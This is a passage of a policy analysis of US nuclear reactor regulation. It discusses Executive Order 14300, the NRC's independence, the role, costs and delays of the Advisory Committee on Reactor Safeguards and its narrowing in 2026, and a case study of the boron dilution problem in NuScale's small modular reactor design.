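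A dissent can also succeed, or at least make managers explain their reasoning. The commissioners, the ACRS and the public can read an objection that would otherwise have stayed in a meeting, as happened with one about boron in NuScale's cooling water. A British licensee's letter of safety concern serves a similar purpose, but the public rarely sees it. The American system's weakness is that managers in the same agency make the final decision, and employees may reasonably worry that dissenting will count against them.

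### Executive Order 14300

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its rules and speed up its reviews. He argued in the order that the agency had tried to protect Americans from remote risks without enough regard for the harm such caution could do, and that billing by the hour rewarded slow reviews. His administration wants to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050.

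The order calls for a final decision within 18 months on a new reactor and within a year on whether an existing one can keep running. The NRC may extend these deadlines only if the applicant is at fault. To enforce them, the order calls for fixed caps on the hourly fees the NRC can recover, as POWER Magazine reported in May 2026.

A cap would give managers a good reason to avoid unnecessary questions. It could also discourage staff from pursuing a difficult problem they find late. In a case like NuScale's, where the applicant kept changing the design, the staff would have to argue that the applicant was at fault for the delay.

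In *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh said of the 18-month target, "We will not issue a decision if it's not safe", and added that the staff would take more time if they needed it. So far, the NRC has sped up without obvious trouble, but several years may pass before anyone can tell whether the faster reviews missed something.

The rewriting of the rules is behind schedule. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the order gave the agency 18 months to issue final rules, which meant by 23 November 2026. In March, officials said they were on target, as the Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported. By September, Nieh expected the work to continue well into 2027. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300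 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), based on the NRC's plans at the start of that month, gives these dates for the final versions:

- very small reactors: January 2027
- the main rule on reactor licensing, oversight and sites: February 2027
- radiation protection: February 2027
- further changes to licensing and oversight: March 2027.

Congress is also changing the law. On 3 December 2026, Trump signed a wider permitting law, which the White House announced in *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). The law includes four nuclear bills, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Summary of the Nuclear Bills*.

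### The White House and the NRC's independence

An earlier order, from February 2025, requires the NRC to send its rules and guidance to a White House office, which reviews those it considers significant. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) found that these reviews took 70 days on average. The office can review a rule twice, before the NRC proposes it and before it becomes final, so the reviews could take up about a quarter of the 18 months. The requirement does not cover decisions on individual reactors, but the rules determine what the staff look for when they review a reactor.

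In June 2025, Trump also dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the NRC. Federal law allows the President to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said he had been fired without cause. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders work toward the same goals. Portuondo (2026) reported in *House Panel Approves Roster Of Nuclear Energy Bills* that Frank Pallone, a senior House Democrat, had threatened to withdraw support for nuclear legislation over the firing and the White House reviews.

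The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September 2026 that Trump's nuclear orders had compromised the NRC's political independence. Nieh rejected this, telling Reuters that the agency follows the administration's general policies, as others do, but makes its own regulatory decisions. Both could be right about the reviews completed so far. Staying independent will be harder when the staff want to refuse or delay a reactor that the White House wants built, because the commissioners voting on it will know that one of their colleagues lost his job.

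Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the NRC, sent Nieh 17 requests on 18 September 2026. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. They asked the NRC to justify each important change and explain how it decides that a new requirement protects people at least as well as the old one. They also asked what evidence would lead it to restore a requirement, and which reviews or inspections it had postponed or narrowed to make time for the rewriting.

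Murray and Kaptur also wanted every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about the changes, along with the managers' responses. These would show whether the specialists who worked on the new rules thought the rules were safe. A lack of dissent would be harder to interpret, since staff may have agreed with the changes or been afraid to object.

In a May 2026 announcement about the first year, the NRC described itself as an agency "built for speed without sacrificing safety" and credited the order with prompting a series of licensing firsts (NRC, 2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance also thinks many of the proposed rules would make licensing more efficient, but wants the NRC to add guardrails so that the public remains adequately protected.

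### Relying on other departments' reviews

The Energy Department and the Defense Department can authorise some reactors without an NRC licence. Under the executive order, if either department has tested a design and shown that it works safely, the NRC should review only new risks from commercial use, not risks the department has already addressed.

The rule the NRC finalised in October 2026 is more cautious, because a company that cites an earlier authorisation must still show that its commercial reactor meets the NRC's own requirements. Voluntary guidance for these applicants took effect on 23 November, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026).

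NRC staff can observe the Energy and Defense departments' reactor reviews, ask questions and offer comments before a commercial application arrives, under guidance described in Camacho (2026), *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*. Supporters point out that both departments have long regulated their own reactors. Opponents fear that the NRC won't be able to double-check the departments' conclusions.

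Whether the NRC can safely rely on another department's work depends on what that department tested. Running a prototype for six months can show that its control rods drop and its coolant flows, but it reveals little about how the metal will age over 40 years. The Energy Department also promotes nuclear power and funds some of the companies whose reactors it reviews. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which is partly why Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the NRC.

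## What the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards adds

The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating it, came into conflict in 1956. That January, a group of companies that included Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor beside Lake Erie, in Michigan. Liquid sodium would cool the reactor, which was designed as a breeder, to produce more nuclear fuel than it used. The ACRS advised the Commission, which had created it in 1953 by merging a committee on reactor hazards with one on reactor sites.

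According to Bowen and colleagues, the committee told the Commission in an internal report that the application did not contain enough information to determine whether the reactor could operate safely. It was also unsure whether the companies could settle its concerns before the reactor's planned start. The Commission issued a construction permit in August anyway, without publishing the report. Congress learned of the committee's doubts from Thomas Murray, a commissioner who opposed the permit.

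The Commission argued that it could go ahead because the permit was conditional. The companies could build the reactor but would have to show that it was safe before running it. Trade unions challenged the permit, and the Supreme Court accepted the Commission's reasoning in 1961. But refusing permission to run a reactor gets harder once a company has spent the money to build it, which is also why ONR sometimes intervenes before construction.

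The reactor started up in 1963. Three years later a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt. The committee had said only that it could not yet tell whether the reactor was safe. It had not predicted this fault, so the accident doesn't prove the committee right.

### The 1957 law

The Michigan permit led the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Commission for Congress, to examine how the Commission licensed reactors. Its staff recommended writing a formal role for the ACRS into law. Insurers and reactor manufacturers testified that the ACRS was good for safety. The report that followed the hearings argued that "full, free, and frank discussion in public" of a reactor's hazards was the surest way to make it safe.

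The law, which Congress passed later in 1957, required the ACRS to review and report on every application for a commercial nuclear plant. Each report had to go into the application's record, and the public could read it unless it contained classified information. The Commission could still overrule the committee, but it could no longer do so secretly.

The same law, usually called the Price-Anderson Act, limited what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident. The government was taking on part of the risk, which probably made the committee's review more attractive to Congress.

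The Commission read the law as also requiring the committee to review amendments to permits and licences. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require review of an amendment only if the commissioners think it advisable. Since then the commissioners have had some control over what the committee reviews, but they cannot stop it from reviewing an application for a new plant.

### How the committee works

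The ACRS can have up to 15 part-time members, whom the government limits to 130 working days a year. The full committee meets about ten times a year, and subcommittees meet more often to question the applicant and the NRC staff in detail. In four recent financial years, 55% of meetings were fully open to the public and another 38% were partly open, with a closed session for commercial secrets. Any member of the public may ask to speak.

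The committee then writes a letter to the commissioners. Members draft it together and argue over the wording until they agree. If the letter recommends changes, the staff publish a reply that explains what they will change or why they disagree. The commissioners settle any remaining dispute. Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, told the commissioners in June 2026 that the committee was "not a gate that you have to go through" (NRC, *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, transcript, 2026).

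The committee's advantage over the staff is that the same people look at the whole design, while the staff divide an application by chapter. Dave Petti, the committee's vice chairman, told the commissioners that members begin by asking how the plant does what any reactor must do: control the nuclear reaction, remove the heat and keep the radioactive material in. Then they work up from the parts, examining new fuels, coolants, materials or valves in more depth. For a familiar part, they check its role in the safety argument but usually don't re-examine the technical details.

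This can lead the committee to ask for less than the staff would. Petti described a company that had measurements from four or five old sodium-cooled reactors, none of which matched its design in scale. NRC guidance could be read as requiring the company to build a new test facility. Petti thought that the old measurements were valuable and that nobody seriously doubted sodium could remove the heat. If the design had a large safety margin, he argued, the company should have to meet only the purpose of the guidance. The staff had written the guidance for water-cooled reactors, which run closer to their heat limits.

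At other times the committee asks for more. Petti said that some applicants had dropped or altered basic design criteria without a good enough reason, which weakened the layers of protection. He also objected to relying on computer models without supporting experiments. The committee wants the record of each construction permit to list the development work still to be done, because the people who review the operating licence years later may not be the ones who noticed what was missing.

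Craig Harrington, another member, told the commissioners that until recently the committee reviewed most applications chapter by chapter, as the staff does, and usually late in the process. It now starts its review when the NRC accepts an application, and works alongside the staff. For the small reactor planned at Clinch River in Tennessee, whose technology was well understood, one or two fact-finding meetings were enough.

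Starting earlier gives the applicant more time to fix a problem. It also brings the committee closer to the staff. Members now meet the staff informally and privately to check that both groups have identified the same new features. If this leads the two groups to agree on the important questions before either has finished, the committee will be less likely to notice a question that the staff missed. Halnon described a "one team effort" and said that the committee kept its independence while working with the staff. Outsiders can check that claim only if the committee still includes its serious disagreements in its public letters.

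### What the committee has changed

Some of the clearest examples date from the 1950s and 1960s. In 1959 a company proposed building a reactor cooled by an organic liquid in Piqua, Ohio. The committee said it could not regard the project as free of undue hazard to the public without a more substantial containment system, and the company agreed to add one. In 1964 the committee raised the possibility that pressure inside the Connecticut Yankee reactor could shoot a control rod out of the core, causing a sudden surge of power. Designers of large water-cooled reactors changed their plans to prevent this. In 1966 the committee wrote that emergency planning was getting too little attention, and minimum requirements for emergency plans eventually followed.

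In more recent cases the committee has mostly refined designs the staff were already examining closely. It discussed Westinghouse's AP1000 at 19 meetings. Because it had already reviewed a smaller version, the AP600, it focused on the changes Westinghouse had made to get more power. It found that most of its earlier conclusions still held but several changes needed more analysis, and later concluded that its concerns had been resolved. It also pressed NuScale about boron in its reactor's cooling water.

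The committee can be useful to the public even when it finds no reason to stop a project. The Palisades plant in Michigan shut down in 2022, and its owner later decided to restart it, which nobody had done with an American nuclear plant before. The committee discussed cracks in the steam generator tubes at a public meeting in September 2025, and people from Michigan phoned in with their worries. The committee concluded that the restart plan was sound, but warned that conditions particular to Palisades might have made the cracking worse and advised the staff how to deal with this.

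Bowen and colleagues collected these cases and favour keeping the committee, so the list is not a random sample. The list also can't show what the staff would have found by themselves. Piqua is stronger evidence than most, because the committee set a specific condition and the company changed the plant. By 2026 the staff had decades of experience with water-cooled reactors, which left the committee less to add on those, but much less experience with reactors that use sodium, helium or molten salt.

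### How much time it takes

Critics say the committee delays reactors. To test this, Bowen and colleagues looked at licensing decisions since 2000 and measured the time between the staff's advanced safety evaluation, which is the version the committee reviews, and the committee's report. This is a rough estimate of the minimum delay the committee adds.

| Approval | Cases | Time from advanced staff evaluation to ACRS report | Share of total licensing time |
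|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permit (approval of a site before choosing a reactor) | 6 | 2.4 months on average | 5.3% |
| Combined licence | 8 | 2.5 months on average | 2.9% |
| Construction permit | 2 (Hermes and Hermes 2) | 3.1 and 1.4 months | 11.3% on average |

The average for early site permits depends heavily on one case, Grand Gulf in Mississippi. Without it, the average falls to 1.6 months, which implies that Grand Gulf took about six months. It was also the only one of the six cases in which the committee recommended that the staff act. The committee wanted them to be more explicit about the danger of explosions from a transport accident on the Mississippi River, and the staff asked the company for more information and analysis. The staff took another 3.7 months to finish after the committee's report, but most of that wait would probably have happened anyway, since the other five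 cases averaged 2.7 months.

With combined licences, it is also hard to tell who was to blame for a delay. After the committee reported, the staff finished four of the eight safety evaluations in about two months and the other four in six to eight months. The time they took did not clearly depend on whether the committee had recommended any action.

The two-month estimate leaves out the time staff and applicants spend preparing for subcommittee meetings before the advanced evaluation is ready, and nobody has published how much time that takes. The South Texas project had 22 of these meetings, while some others had one or two. But the NRC can continue its environmental review while the committee works, so removing the committee might not always bring the decision forward by the full two months.

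The percentages also depend on how long everything else takes. Combined licences took 85 months on average, so even a slow committee would have been a small part of the total. If the NRC meets its new 18-month deadline, the same 2.5 months would be 14%. Critics have a better case now than they did ten years ago, unless the committee gets faster too. It did get faster between the two Hermes projects. Subcommittees spent about 53 hours on the first and 19 on the second, and the staff finished their evaluation of Hermes 2 only two days after the committee reported.

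### How much it costs

The committee cost between $5.4 million and $6.3 million a year in the four financial years that Bowen and colleagues examined, from 2014 to 2023. In 2023 the members received $836,000 between them, or about $70,000 each. Almost three-quarters of the committee's cost went to the full-time federal employees who support the members.

Dividing the total by the number of reports gives $183,000 to $245,000 per report. This is a crude average, because one report may follow dozens of meetings on a new reactor and another may follow two meetings on a single technical method. The committee doesn't charge each applicant for its review, so better figures aren't public. The totals also exclude the time NRC staff and applicants spend preparing for meetings and answering questions, which Bowen and colleagues think could cost as much as the committee or more.

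If it costs the same again, the full cost in 2023 was about $11 million. At that rate, the committee would pay for itself by preventing one billion-dollar mistake about every 90 years. A mistake of that size is plausible, since a company can lose more than that by closing a large reactor early. This estimate leaves out the cost of delay, which could be much larger than the committee's budget if a finished design is waiting for a permit.

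### Why accepted recommendations prove little

The committee reported that the NRC had implemented or would implement about 85% of the committee's recommendations from the 2023 financial year in full, and the rest in part. Bowen and colleagues take this as a sign that the recommendations are meaningful.

The figure shows that the staff don't ignore the committee, but we can learn little from it about whether the advice made any reactor safer. A recommendation to issue a permit, or to do something the staff already planned, is easy to accept. A request for clearer wording also counts as much as a request for a stronger containment. A committee that wanted a high score could get one by avoiding anything the staff might reject. Judging a British company's assessors by how many of their findings managers turn down has the same problem.

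The committee's most important early advice would have lowered its score. In 1956 the committee said it did not have enough information about the Michigan reactor, but the Commission issued the permit anyway. Some of the committee's useful work would not count at all, because when an applicant fixes a problem after a difficult subcommittee meeting, the committee has nothing left to recommend about it.

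A researcher could learn more from past reviews by taking each serious problem in the committee's letters and asking whether the staff had already found it, what the applicant changed as a result, and how much that cost. Most of the documents are public. To supply some of the missing information on costs, Bowen and colleagues want the NRC to disclose how many hours its staff spend dealing with the committee, and the committee to estimate its charges for each type of review.

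### Who decides what is novel

Over the decades, the NRC's own rules gave the committee more work than the law required, including reviewing every application to extend a reactor's licence and periodically reviewing the agency's safety research. The committee could also start studies on its own initiative.

Executive Order 14300 reversed this trend. It cut the committee to its legal minimum and required the NRC to focus the committee's reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The committee responded with a checklist. One member with the relevant expertise now reads a document and recommends whether the committee should review it, and the others discuss the recommendation. Previously, every member read the document before the committee decided whether to review it. Halnon said the committee would probably no longer take up some subjects it had written about before the order.

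A novelty test makes sense for repeat applications. If the NRC has already approved a reactor, the committee can learn more from a list of what has changed than from reviewing the whole design again. But somebody has to recognise that a feature is new. The company at San Onofre thought its replacement steam generators were familiar enough to adopt without asking permission, and the cracks at Hunterston B developed in reactors that had been running for decades. A single member screening a document could miss such a problem, especially if it comes from how two familiar parts interact.

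The phrase "novel or noteworthy" would let the committee examine an old type of problem that had become serious. But the committee and the NRC's web page about it use "unique, novel and noteworthy", which, read literally, would exclude a serious problem that was not new. Members seem to use the phrase as a guide to where to spend their time, and they have continued to look at the whole safety argument for each new reactor.

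### The November 2026 rule

The NRC announced on 12 November 2026 that it would write the committee's narrower role into its regulations. In the announcement, carried by Newsroom America, NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the change would focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most". Halnon also supported the change. The rule followed five days later.

The NRC is making the change through a direct final rule, a procedure that agencies use when they don't expect much opposition. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives "significant adverse comments" by 17 December (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026). The NRC published an identical proposed rule on the same day, so that it could continue through the ordinary process if someone objected. Bureaucracy Times notes that the change could therefore go through with less scrutiny than usual.

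The most detailed account comes from Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an article for investors that strongly favours the rule. The main changes are:

- The committee will no longer automatically review licence renewals, although the commissioners can still ask it to look at an unusual one.
- It will no longer start its own general studies without the commissioners' approval.
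- It will stop its three-yearly reviews of the NRC's safety research.
- Its reports must concentrate on the parts of a reactor that matter most to safety, and leave out subjects such as security, routine radiation protection and emergency planning beyond the site.

Gayed argues that the committee had become a second regulator, rechecking work that the NRC's full-time staff had already finished and adding months of delay. Petti and Harrington deny that the work is duplicated, because the staff check chapters against requirements while the committee examines the safety argument as a whole. Their answer is convincing for how the committee works now, but weaker for the years when it also went chapter by chapter.

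The estimated savings don't support the claim that licence renewals were the main bottleneck. Gayed reports that ending the automatic reviews would save 87.5 hours of work and $23,000 in travel for each of 85 expected renewals. That is about two weeks of one person's time per renewal, and about 7,400 hours in all. Ending the research reviews would save 73,100 hours, almost ten times as many. The committee had also already made renewals quicker. After the first eight, it dropped the subcommittee meeting and shortened the full committee meeting, which cut the time applicants and staff spent with it by two-thirds. Bowen and colleagues agree that the NRC could reconsider the requirement to review renewals, now that it has so much experience with them.

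The limits on subjects are harder to defend. One of the committee's best-known contributions is its 1966 warning about emergency planning, but the new rule would put planning beyond the site outside its scope. Another warning may be less necessary now that the NRC has detailed requirements for emergency plans. But many of the new reactors have smaller emergency zones, or none beyond the site boundary, and whether that is safe depends on how the reactor behaves in an accident, which is the committee's speciality.

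Whether the new role is the legal minimum is also debatable. The NRC describes the minimum as reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards. The law, which the agency quotes on the same page, requires the committee to advise on the hazards of "proposed or existing reactor facilities". An opponent could argue that this includes reactors running for 60 years. The NRC could reply that the committee may still advise on those reactors when the commissioners ask, and that the law doesn't mention renewals.

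An objection that led the NRC to withdraw the direct final rule might not change much in practice, because the committee had already revised its bylaws, subcommittees and methods by June to comply with the executive order.

### Should the committee choose for itself?

Neither an executive order nor an NRC rule can cancel the reviews that the law requires. In April 2026 the committee still had to report on every application for a construction permit or operating licence, even for a reactor almost identical to one it had already approved. Members of Congress have proposed changing the law, and the dispute is partly about whether the commissioners or the committee itself should decide which applications the committee can skip.

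Leaving the choice to the commissioners has advantages, because they can see the whole agency's workload and have made this choice for licence amendments since 1962. A committee that chooses its own work may also find reasons to keep doing all of it, which is close to what Gayed says happened.

Bowen and colleagues want Congress to steer the committee towards novel issues but let its members decide whether each application needs their review. They stress the committee's independence because the Trump administration has challenged the independence of the NRC as a whole. Commissioners under pressure to approve a reactor quickly might prefer not to ask for advice that could delay it. In 1956 the Commission at least had the committee's advice before it went ahead.

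If the committee reviews something it could have skipped, the NRC and the applicant lose some money and perhaps a month or two. It is worse if the commissioners skip a review that was needed, because there is then no committee letter and the problem may not appear until the reactor is running. This also favours letting the committee choose what to review, provided that it publishes a short reason whenever it declines a review and the NRC reports how long the committee's reviews take.

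The commissioners would still have considerable influence, because they appoint the members. In May 2026 the NRC published its *Request for Qualified Candidates for Appointment to the Advisory Committee*, with applications open until the end of July. Halnon told the commissioners that members "make independent decisions, but we do have constraints", and listed the law, the executive order and the commissioners' expectations.

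## The boron dilution problem in the NuScale reactor

In February 2020 the NRC staff issued an evaluation of NuScale's design with no open items. By the end of that month, members of the ACRS had pointed out a danger that led NuScale to change the reactor. The company, the staff and the committee all produced dated documents, so outsiders can trace who noticed what.

### How the water loses its boron

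A NuScale module is a tall steel vessel with the reactor core near the bottom. The core heats water, which rises through a wide central pipe, the riser, and spills over the top. The water then sinks through the surrounding space, the downcomer, where the steam generator tubes cool it, and returns to the core. A second steel vessel, the containment, fits closely around the first and stands in a pool.

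The reactor's water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps hold back the chain reaction. The reactor needs the most boron when its fuel is fresh and very little when the fuel is due for replacement. Control rods also absorb neutrons, but early in the fuel's life they are not always enough. Xenon, a by-product of fission, absorbs neutrons too, but it decays within days. At a meeting on 2 March 2020, transcribed in ACRS's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards NuScale Subcommittee* (2020), committee member Jose March-Leuba asked whether a fresh core would stay shut down without boron or xenon. Ben Bristol, who supervised NuScale's analysis of heat and water flow, said it would not.

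When borated water boils, the steam carries away very little boron. After a pipe break or a loss of electric power, NuScale's emergency cooling valves open. Steam escapes through the upper valves, condenses on the cold containment wall and runs back through the lower valves into the downcomer. Over several hours the boron collects in the core and riser, while the downcomer fills with almost pure water. Dilution can also start before the valves open if the water level drops below the top of the riser. Circulation then stops, and steam condenses on the steam generator tubes and drips into the downcomer.

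If the diluted water enters the core slowly, it mixes with water that has plenty of boron, and the reactor stays shut down. If a large amount entered at once, the chain reaction could restart and might damage the fuel.

### What NuScale and the staff had already considered

Reactor designers list the physical processes that could matter in an accident and rank them to help decide what to test and model. NuScale did this in 2008 and again in 2015. Lu, an engineer on the NRC staff, argues in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* (2020) that the initial ranking missed boron dilution and that by 2015 it was too late to change the framework of the design. The public copy omits what the two rankings said about boron. According to the NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation*, a reply to Lu, NuScale later blamed the problem partly on how it had carried out the ranking's recommendations.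 NuScale may therefore have received useful advice that it did not follow.

On 29 May 2018, the staff raised the subject in a formal question, which NuScale (2019) reprinted with its answer. NuScale had told them that it did not need to show that the core would stay shut down during long-term cooling, because nothing could push a large volume of diluted water into it. The staff pointed out that water with little boron would collect in the containment and flow back through the lower valves. They mentioned that the NRC had examined a similar danger in conventional reactors, and asked NuScale to calculate where the boron would go and what the worst case would do to the core.

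NuScale answered in September of that year, replaced its answer in July 2019 and expanded it in November. It calculated that the concentration of boron in the core would rise over the first three days, and that the core would not become diluted within seven days. The returning water might contain less boron, but it would flow in only as fast as the core boiled water off. NuScale therefore concluded that there was "no credible means" for a large slug of unmixed water to enter the core.

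The staff reviewed the calculations with NuScale in an October 2019 audit and eventually accepted its case. But the calculations covered only an undisturbed reactor, not what would happen if an operator or a sudden change in pressure moved the diluted water in the downcomer.

### The committee's objection

The ACRS reviewed the staff's first draft of the accident chapter in July 2019 and found no serious problem. That September it chose five subjects spanning multiple chapters for closer review, one of which was boron dilution and the possibility of the reactor restarting after shutdown.

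At meetings in February 2020, committee members pointed out the diluted water in the downcomer. On 27 February NuScale filed a condition report, an internal record of a fault, which the NRC supervisor said followed those meetings. Four days later, Bristol still told the committee that the movement of boron mostly helped, because boron gathered in the core, and that the reactor did not need a system for adding more. March-Leuba objected to the claim, made on a slide, that such a system would not make the design safer. Joy Rempe, another member, was less sure that it would, because new equipment could bring its own hazards.

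In April the committee agreed that the staff had resolved all 34 earlier open items in the accident chapter, but it listed boron dilution as a new one. ACRS's *Summary Report* (2020) explains that members worried diluted water could rush into the core when natural circulation restarted or the lower emergency valves suddenly opened. March-Leuba also criticised an early version of NuScale's remedy for depending on ten valves, calling them "10 single failure points", according to Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*.

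The committee made its strongest statement on 1 June, in ACRS's *NuScale Areas of Focus* (2020). It told the staff that it could not reach a final conclusion on the safety of the design until the boron problem was resolved to its satisfaction. In the NRC's *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020), the staff responded to this point with a single sentence acknowledging the committee's viewpoint. Ho Nieh, now the NRC's chairman, signed the reply as head of the office that reviews reactors.

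### Holes in the riser

NuScale had amended its application in May. It added holes partway up the riser, so that water containing boron could still reach the downcomer after the water level fell below the top of the riser. It also changed the signals that open the emergency valves, so that the valves would open before much diluted water had built up. March-Leuba told the committee in July that calculations by both NuScale and the staff showed that these changes worked (ACRS's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Open Session* (2020)).

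But when the emergency valves open, the water level drops below the holes as well. NuScale acknowledged that the downcomer then loses its boron within a few hours. Operators would eventually have to refill the reactor, and the added water could push the diluted water into the core.

### Lu's non-concurrence

The committee asked about these recovery actions on 3 June, and Lu and several colleagues began to calculate what they might do. On 6 July Lu finished a report to support a non-concurrence, or written objection. Lu agreed that the holes had greatly improved mixing before the valves opened, but examined three ways in which operators might add water afterwards:

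- Cold water sprayed into the top of the reactor would condense steam and lower the pressure, which would draw diluted water into the core. In a preliminary calculation, this replaced all the water in the core in less than a minute.
- Water pumped into the containment at 100 gallons a minute would raise the level there and push diluted water into the core over about 15 minutes.
- Cold water injected into the riser would collapse the steam bubbles, and diluted water could surge up from below to fill the space. Lu had not yet worked out the consequences.

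For each of the first two, Lu estimated that the dilution would add about 21 dollars of reactivity, a measure of how strongly conditions favour the chain reaction. At one dollar above the level where the reaction just sustains itself, power can multiply within a fraction of a second.

March-Leuba reached a similar figure with simple arithmetic. The water in a fresh core has about 1,200 parts per million of boron. Removing each part per million adds about 0.0001 of reactivity, so removing all of it adds about 0.12. A dollar of reactivity is about 0.006, so the total is about 20 dollars. Inserted control rods would cancel much of this, but Lu thought enough would remain to restart the reactor.

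Lu also doubted NuScale's calculations for an undisturbed reactor, which assumed that water in the core and the riser mixed completely. Lu calculated that with slightly less mixing, the reactor would restart in about 20 hours even with every control rod inserted. The report recommended a passive system for adding boron, which Lu believed NuScale could design without delaying the review.

### The supervisor's reply

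Lu's supervisor agreed that NuScale had identified the problem late, that the downcomer would become diluted and that the original risk assessment had left this out. But the supervisor thought the staff had enough evidence to approve the design.

One disagreement was about which accidents the staff had to analyse. The injection system shuts itself off when the water level falls, and restarting it takes several deliberate steps. Operating procedures would prohibit restarting it when that was unsafe, so the supervisor classed an unsafe restart as an operator error, outside the scope of the accident chapter. The staff had considered such errors when reviewing the risk assessment.

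The supervisor also relied on work by the NRC's research office, which found that injecting water into the riser might cause a violent surge of power, but only after an unlikely series of failures. A small pipe would have to break, the control rods fail to go in, and the emergency valves fail. Operators would then have to somehow lower the pressure without those valves, and then inject water much faster than the normal 22 gallons a minute. The research office also expected boiling to keep the water in the core and riser circulating, as it had in experiments elsewhere.

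For the undisturbed reactor, the supervisor cited tests in which boron was well mixed wherever the water boiled. NuScale had also repeated its calculation with a more pessimistic assumption about the water below the boiling region, and the core stayed shut down.

Lu and the research office were partly analysing different accidents. The research office's worst case began with control rods failing to insert, whereas Lu feared that the reactor could restart with all the rods inserted. The supervisor's answer to Lu's case depended more on good mixing and on procedures that nobody had written yet.

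### Approval with work left to do

The committee debated the evidence in public on 10 July. March-Leuba called the consequences of adding 20 dollars of reactivity "terrifying". Pete Riccardella objected that this was not a fact, and Walt Kirchner, who led the committee's review, preferred "unanalyzed". Dennis Bley pointed out that the boron was still in the reactor, so if all the water mixed completely, the core would be no worse off than before the accident. The outcome therefore depended on how fast the diluted water reached the core and how well it mixed. March-Leuba replied that nobody had shown the committee a documented calculation of either.

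On 29 July the committee recommended certifying the design. It found reasonable assurance that a company could build and run the reactor without undue risk to the public (ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020)). But it asked to review three unfinished items: tests of the emergency valves, a way to recover safely from boron dilution, and an updated risk assessment. It noted that operators would have no way to measure where the boron was.

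NuScale, the staff's managers and the committee therefore all considered the design acceptable. The committee could reach this view without settling the argument because the NRC could examine the recovery procedures later, when a company applied for a licence to build and run the reactor. But if no procedure proved safe enough, the company would have to change a certified design.

The committee continued to raise the issue. In October, March-Leuba (2020), in *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*, accepted that it was reasonable to wait for the rest of the plant's design, but argued that the NRC should not license a plant without thoroughly reviewing the risk. Even if refilling went well at first, natural circulation would restart once water overflowed the riser, and this could sweep any remaining diluted water into the core. In November, ACRS (2020) told the staff that it disagreed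 with their response to three of its conclusions and recommendations on boron.

### The 2025 design

NuScale later submitted a more powerful version, with modules that each produce about 77 megawatts of electricity instead of 50, and the NRC approved it in 2025. According to ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025), NuScale added more holes and slots to the riser because of concerns raised in the first review. It also put baskets of boron in the containment, where the boron dissolves into the water returning to the core.

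The committee concluded that these changes had resolved its concerns about the reactor restarting. The smallest margin NuScale calculated was still narrow, so the committee asked the company to work out how much extra safety its cautious assumptions provided. The staff had run their own detailed flow simulations and found that the boron mixed well enough.

The baskets add boron passively, which Lu had recommended and the supervisor had called unnecessary. NuScale evidently found a passive system practical, and the committee no longer had to rely on future operators to avoid the danger. The change does not prove that the 2020 design was unsafe, since the extra boron also let NuScale drop its request for an exemption from a rule on controlling the chain reaction. NuScale had needed the exemption because the earlier reactor could restart at low power if a control rod stuck.

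### How serious was the danger?

The published estimates of how often an accident would damage the core of one module differ enormously:

| Estimate | Accidents per million years |
|---|---|
| NuScale's risk assessment, without boron dilution | 0.0003 |
| Lu's estimate for boron dilution after an operator error | 0.33 to 33 |
| NRC benchmark | Fewer than 100 |

Lu multiplied the frequency of events that open the emergency valves (at least once in 1,000 years) by the share of the fuel cycle with enough boron to matter (a third) and the chance that operators wrongly add water (between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100). This gives 0.33 to 3.3 accidents per million years. Lu's upper figure is ten times higher than the top of this range, and the valves would have to open about once a century to produce it. Lu may have intended this, since several fairly common faults can open the valves, but the report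 does not include this step.

Lu also assumed that every such error would lead to core damage, which the research office's work on mixing gives some reason to doubt. Even with that assumption, Lu's highest figure is within the NRC's benchmark, although a plant could have up to 12 modules. Lu had a stronger case for rejecting the design under the rules, which do not allow the reactor to return to power during a design-basis accident with all its control rods inserted. The supervisor answered that this rule did not cover an accident involving this kind of operator error.

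If Lu was roughly right, NuScale's own figure was too low by a factor of at least 1,000. The committee said that NuScale could not support its claim of very large margins while the risk assessment left out boron dilution, though it did not endorse Lu's estimate.

### Who found it, and why so late

The committee's contribution was to challenge an answer about boron dilution that the staff had accepted. The NRC already knew of the problem in older reactors, the staff had asked NuScale about it in 2018, and by October 2019 Lu had questioned the company's assumptions about mixing. There is good evidence that the committee changed the reactor, because the supervisor connected NuScale's condition report with the committee's meetings, and the committee linked the May design changes to its review in its final letter. The staff might have reopened the question on their own, but they had already closed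 their list of open items.

The committee and Lu also helped each other. The committee's question in June prompted Lu's calculations, and Lu presented the results to its members the day before their debate.

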